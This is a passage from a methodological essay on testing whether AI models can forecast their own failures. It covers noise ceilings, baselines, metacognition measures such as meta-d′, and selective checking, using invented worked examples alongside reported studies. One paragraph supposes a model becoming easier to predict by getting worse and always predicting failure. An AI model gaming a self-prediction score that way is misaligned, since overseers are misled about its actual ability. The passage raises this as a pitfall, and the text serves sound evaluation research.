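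None of this is evidence that the model's forecast relies on self-knowledge. The other models' average has the same correlation, and it can be calculated without querying the model. If condition D is hard for every model, general knowledge of what is hard would produce the same forecast. The example doesn't rule out self-knowledge either, because this model hardly differs from the others. A better test would include conditions under which this model fails and most others succeed, or the reverse.

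### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling, the best correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, depends on how noisy the measured rates are:

ceiling = √(variance of the true rates / variance of the measured rates)

For a large set of conditions with rates spread like those in the example, the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.77 with five attempts per condition, 0.93 with 20 and 0.98 with 100. A correlation of 0.60 is therefore close to the best possible with five attempts but mediocre with 100.

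The true rates are unknown, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulating pairs of repeat measurements from the measured rates and calculating how well the two repeats agree. The ceiling is the square root of that agreement, because both repeats contain noise, whereas a perfect forecast contains none. They exclude any combination of model and evaluation with an agreement below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71.

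They also had to drop nine combinations because the model never misbehaved under any test condition, so there was nothing to rank. A forecast of zero everywhere would have been exactly right for these combinations, but only absolute error could have measured its accuracy. Testers who want to use correlation need conditions under which the system sometimes fails.

Sampling noise limits how low the absolute error can go, just as it limits how high the correlation can go. With 20 attempts under each of the four conditions, even a perfect forecast would miss the measured rates by about 0.07 on average. A test of that size could not show that the other models' average is off by 0.05.

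### Which baseline for which claim

A forecast can pass one comparison and fail another, depending on what somebody wants to claim for it.

| Claim about the forecast | What it has to beat |
|---|---|
| It distinguishes between conditions | The base rate, applied to every condition |
| It adds to the confidence the system already has | The system's confidence in single answers, averaged by condition |
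| It concerns this system rather than AI in general | The same question about a generic AI agent |
| It relies on privileged access | An outside predictor with the same record of past behaviour |
| It captures what is unusual about this system | Other models' measured failure rates |

The base rate has to come from the development conditions, since nobody knows the average result under the test conditions in advance. Zeng and colleagues' skill score calculates it from the test results, which makes their baseline slightly harder to beat than one a forecaster could use.

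Average confidence is an easily overlooked baseline. If the addition model's confidence on three-column cascades averages 80%, that implies a 20% failure rate, and an error model that predicts failures no better than this was not worth building. A forecast made before an attempt should be compared with confidence measured before the attempt, not with confidence in the finished answer.

An outside predictor needs the same examples, the same descriptions of the conditions and as much tuning as the system under test. Otherwise, a gap in their accuracy may come from the data or tuning. Each system should predict the other's failures as well as its own, following the two-way comparison Binder and colleagues used with their models.

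A self-forecast can still be useful even if it is less accurate than a prediction based on other models' measured rates. Those rates don't exist for a task no model has attempted, so a self-forecast may be the best prediction available. Blandfort and Pawar use the rates to separate shared difficulty from what is specific to one model, and don't require a self-forecast to beat them.

Testers also have to decide in advance what they will conclude from a small difference. Blandfort and Pawar treated an advantage of less than 0.05 in correlation as negligible. They would conclude that self-prediction had no more than a negligible advantage if the upper end of the 95% interval fell below 0.05, and call the result inconclusive if the interval included zero but extended past 0.05. When they showed models the exact test items, asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general changed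 the correlation by −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.03, so they could rule out an advantage of 0.05. Their comparison of large and small models was inconclusive by the same rule.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Psychologists face a related problem when they measure how well people assess themselves. If someone finds a task easy, their confidence will usually separate their right answers from their wrong ones well, even if they are no better at self-assessment than someone who finds the task hard.

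Their usual solution comes from signal detection theory, which applies to tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a model has to say whether a sum needs a carry into the hundreds. It says yes for 84% of the sums that need one and for 16% of those that don't. The theory assumes that each sum produces a noisy internal signal and that the model says yes when the signal passes a cut-off. The distance between the average signals for the two kinds of sum, in standard deviations, is

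*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(0.84) − Φ⁻¹(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2

In the simplest version of the theory, confidence grows with the signal's distance from the cut-off. When *d*′ is 2, an ideal observer, who uses all the information in the signal, gets an AUC of 0.80 for telling right answers from wrong ones. When *d*′ is 1, the AUC falls to 0.66 because the task is harder, even though the observer is still ideal.

Meta-*d*′ removes this effect. It is the *d*′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio. If the actual *d*′ on the carry task is 2 and the ratings match those of an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, so the confidence reflects only part of the available information. An M-ratio above 1 would mean that the confidence reflects information that wasn't used in the answer.

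*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with 10,000 to 20,000 trials each. All the M-ratios fell between 0.5 and 1. On one task, detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but not by enough to settle whether the difference matters in practice.

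The M-ratio, which divides meta-*d*′ by *d*′, doesn't fully correct for performance. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on large datasets of human decisions. Uncorrected measures, including AUC, rose strongly as the task got easier, while the M-ratio fell slightly. Subtracting *d*′ from meta-*d*′ instead of dividing left a larger dependence on performance, and the results in *Measuring metacognitive performance* agree. The M-ratio was also unstable from day to day. Even with 400 trials, agreement between scores from different days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

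To check that the measures respond to what they should, Rahnev deliberately corrupted the data. In a few percent of the trials, he lowered the confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures dropped. Testers of failure forecasts could similarly swap some forecasts between conditions and check that their score gets worse.

Meta-*d*′ has no natural meaning for open-ended questions, where the model isn't choosing between two answers. Cacioli shows that forcing the data into that form pushes the M-ratio towards 1 whatever the quality of the confidence, and instead uses

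information score = (information that confidence gives about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness)

with both parts in bits. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, so the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Half of its answers have high confidence, and 98% of those are right. The other half have low confidence, and 62% of those are right. Knowing the confidence reduces the average uncertainty to 0.55 bits, so the score is 0.17/0.72, or about 24%. Cacioli's four models scored between 15% and 30% on trivia. Their order on this measure matched the order of how much each would gain by declining its least confident answers, although four models would line up by luck once in 24 times.

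These measures need enough failures to be informative. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports M-ratios only as exploratory, because the dataset was small, accuracy was often near 100% and the models used a narrow range of confidence. The measures also all concern confidence in single answers, so a high M-ratio is not evidence that a system has an error model. Someone deciding which answers to double-check will care more about the AUC than the M-ratio, because they need to spot failures even when the difficulty of the task makes them hard to spot.

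### What a learning forecast needs

A test of learning forecasts has the same five steps, with training between the forecasts and the measurements. If the trainers change the data, settings or length of the run after reading the forecasts, the forecasts are about a run that never took place.

In this invented example, the addition model forecasts how often it will fail after practising on a particular training set.

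| Longest cascade | Before | Forecast for after | Measured after | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Two columns | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Three columns | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Five columns | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.50 | 0 |

The forecast rates correlate with the measured ones at 0.81, but assuming that nothing will change gives 0.88. Conditions that are hard before training tend to be hard afterwards, so a forecaster can predict the rates well without predicting the effects of training. The forecast changes correlate with the actual changes at −0.13. The model forecast its largest improvement on five-column cascades, the only condition where training produced no improvement.

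If a condition's measured failure rate before training is too high by chance, the condition will appear to improve even if training does nothing. The testers should therefore give the forecaster the results from one batch of sums and calculate the change in failure rate from a second batch.

Testing a forecast of what a model will fail to learn takes more than one training run, because results can vary between runs. Suppose the model masters five-column cascades in three runs out of five and fails on all of them in the other two. The average failure rate is 40%, which describes none of the five runs. A more useful forecast would give the probability that a run ends without the skill. Testing ten thousand sums after a single run measures that run precisely but doesn't show how the next one will turn out. The noise ceiling for learning forecasts has to include this variation between runs, which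 Luo and colleagues found to be large for some tasks.

All runs on the same training set should go together, either in development or in the final test. Holding out conditions isn't enough, because a forecaster that has seen the result of one run can already predict most of what a second run on the same data will do.

Besides the assumption that present failures persist, there are two strong baselines for a learning forecast. One is the average change after training on other data, which did better than Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts in the study of spillover. The other is a trial run, in which the trainers use perhaps 1% of the training budget, or train a much smaller model, and extrapolate from the result. A trial run requires some training first, but if it identifies the remaining failures more accurately with the same resources, there is little reason to use the model's forecast.

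### When learning to predict changes the system

Training a model to forecast its failures changes its weights, so testers have to measure its failure rates again after training and score its forecasts against the new rates. Blandfort and Pawar trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict how strongly it favours the answer "yes" on different kinds of question. On kinds left out of the training, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. For Gemma-4-31B, whose behaviour hardly changed, the two correlations were almost identical.

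Researchers should also recalculate the baselines after training. After similar training, Gemma's direct self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41 in correlation. But the average of other models' behaviour also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, with a gain of 0.12, because the training had made Gemma behave more like them. Subtracting that gain leaves 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. When the researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of single answers, the same subtraction left almost no gain.

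A model could also become easier to predict by getting worse. If it used to get half of its five-column cascades right and now fails on all of them, it can forecast its failures perfectly by always predicting failure. A report on better self-prediction should therefore also give the failure rates before and after.

### Scoring the system and its predictor together

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model and its failure predictor as a pair. If it scored predictors alone, a model that always fails would win. The predictor, or assessor, may use the model's activations but not its answers.

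Brier scores are hard to compare between assessors of different models. An assessor that always forecasts a model's average success rate scores about 0.05 if the model fails 5% of the time and 0.25 if it fails half the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use the Winkler score, which rescales the Brier score so that a perfect assessor gets 1 and one that always forecasts the average gets 0.

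Their main tool is the accuracy-rejection curve. The assessor rejects the questions with the lowest estimated chance of success, and the curve plots the model's accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. The curve also shows the predictably valid region, which is the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while the model's error rate on them stays within a set tolerance.

Pacchiardi and colleagues built 12 simple assessors for each of 41 models, using only the text of difficult exam questions. Most were barely better or worse than chance, and a few reached an AUC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15. The best pairs of model and assessor kept a good share of the questions when 20% errors were allowed, but far fewer at 10%, and different pairs did best at different tolerances. The shares were all smaller on a benchmark that the assessors had not trained on.

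Rabanser and Papernot give a formula that helps interpret the drop. If a model is right on a share *a* of its inputs and keeps a share *c* of them, the best possible accuracy on the ones it keeps is 1 when *c* is no more than *a*, and *a*/*c* otherwise. The most accurate model in PredictaBoard was right 75% of the time. If the questions it got right were all ranked above the ones it got wrong, it could keep 94% of the questions at an error tolerance of 20% and 83% at 10%. So the stricter tolerance doesn't by itself explain the sharp fall. Either the assessors missed patterns in the failures, or some failures were too random to predict.

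These assessors are only a starting point, because they are basic classifiers with no access to activations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The method also chooses each threshold using the test results. In practice, someone who wants at most 10% errors has to set the threshold beforehand and may then miss the target.

### Do the forecasts prevent failures?

Suppose the addition model fails on 200 of 1,000 sums, and a person has time to check 200. The model keeps the other 800, so its coverage is 80%. This table uses invented numbers to compare ways of choosing which sums to give the person.

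| How the 200 sums are chosen | Failures among the other 800 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 160 | 20% |
| Outside predictor | 90 | 11% |
| Self-forecast | 80 | 10% |
| Perfect ordering | 0 | 0% |

The comparison is fair only because every method hands over the same number of sums. A cautious system that handed over 600 would probably leave fewer failures than any realistic method here, even with poor forecasts. The random row is a control that shows how much of the benefit comes from the checking alone.

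Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from the perfect ordering the selective-classification gap. The gap is 10 percentage points for the self-forecast. Rabanser and Papernot point out that researchers often average accuracy over every level of coverage, which favours models that were accurate to begin with. They also point out that a higher AUC doesn't guarantee a better average. Reporting the result at the coverage people intend to use is safer.

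The results in the table depend only on the order of the forecasts, but calibration also matters when some failures cost more than others. A 5% chance of a $2,000 mistake on an invoice has an expected loss of $100, compared with $30 for a 60% chance of a $50 mistake. The person should check the invoice first, although the $50 mistake is much more likely. The final score should then be the total cost of the remaining mistakes plus the cost of checking.

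Servajean and Servajean tested something close to this by telling models that one of two possible answers was risky if wrong. All three models gave the risky answer less often, as they should, but a model could do that by switching some of its answers at random. It matters more whether the model switched the answers that were most likely to be wrong.

The methods being compared must also use equal compute. If forecasting failure on a sum takes as much computation as solving it, the system could instead solve every sum twice and hand over those where the two answers differ. A self-forecast that performs worse than this has no practical value for such sums, however well it correlates with the failure rates. A short forecast is more likely to be worthwhile on long agent tasks, where a second attempt takes a lot of compute.

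To test whether a model's forecasts of its own failures help it choose what to practice, testers can give several identical copies of the model the same training budget. Some copies choose their practice by forecasting what they will still get wrong, some by their current failure rates, some by recent progress, and some at random. The computation used for forecasting counts toward the budget. After several runs of each method, the testers compare how often the copies fail under conditions that none of them used to choose their practice.
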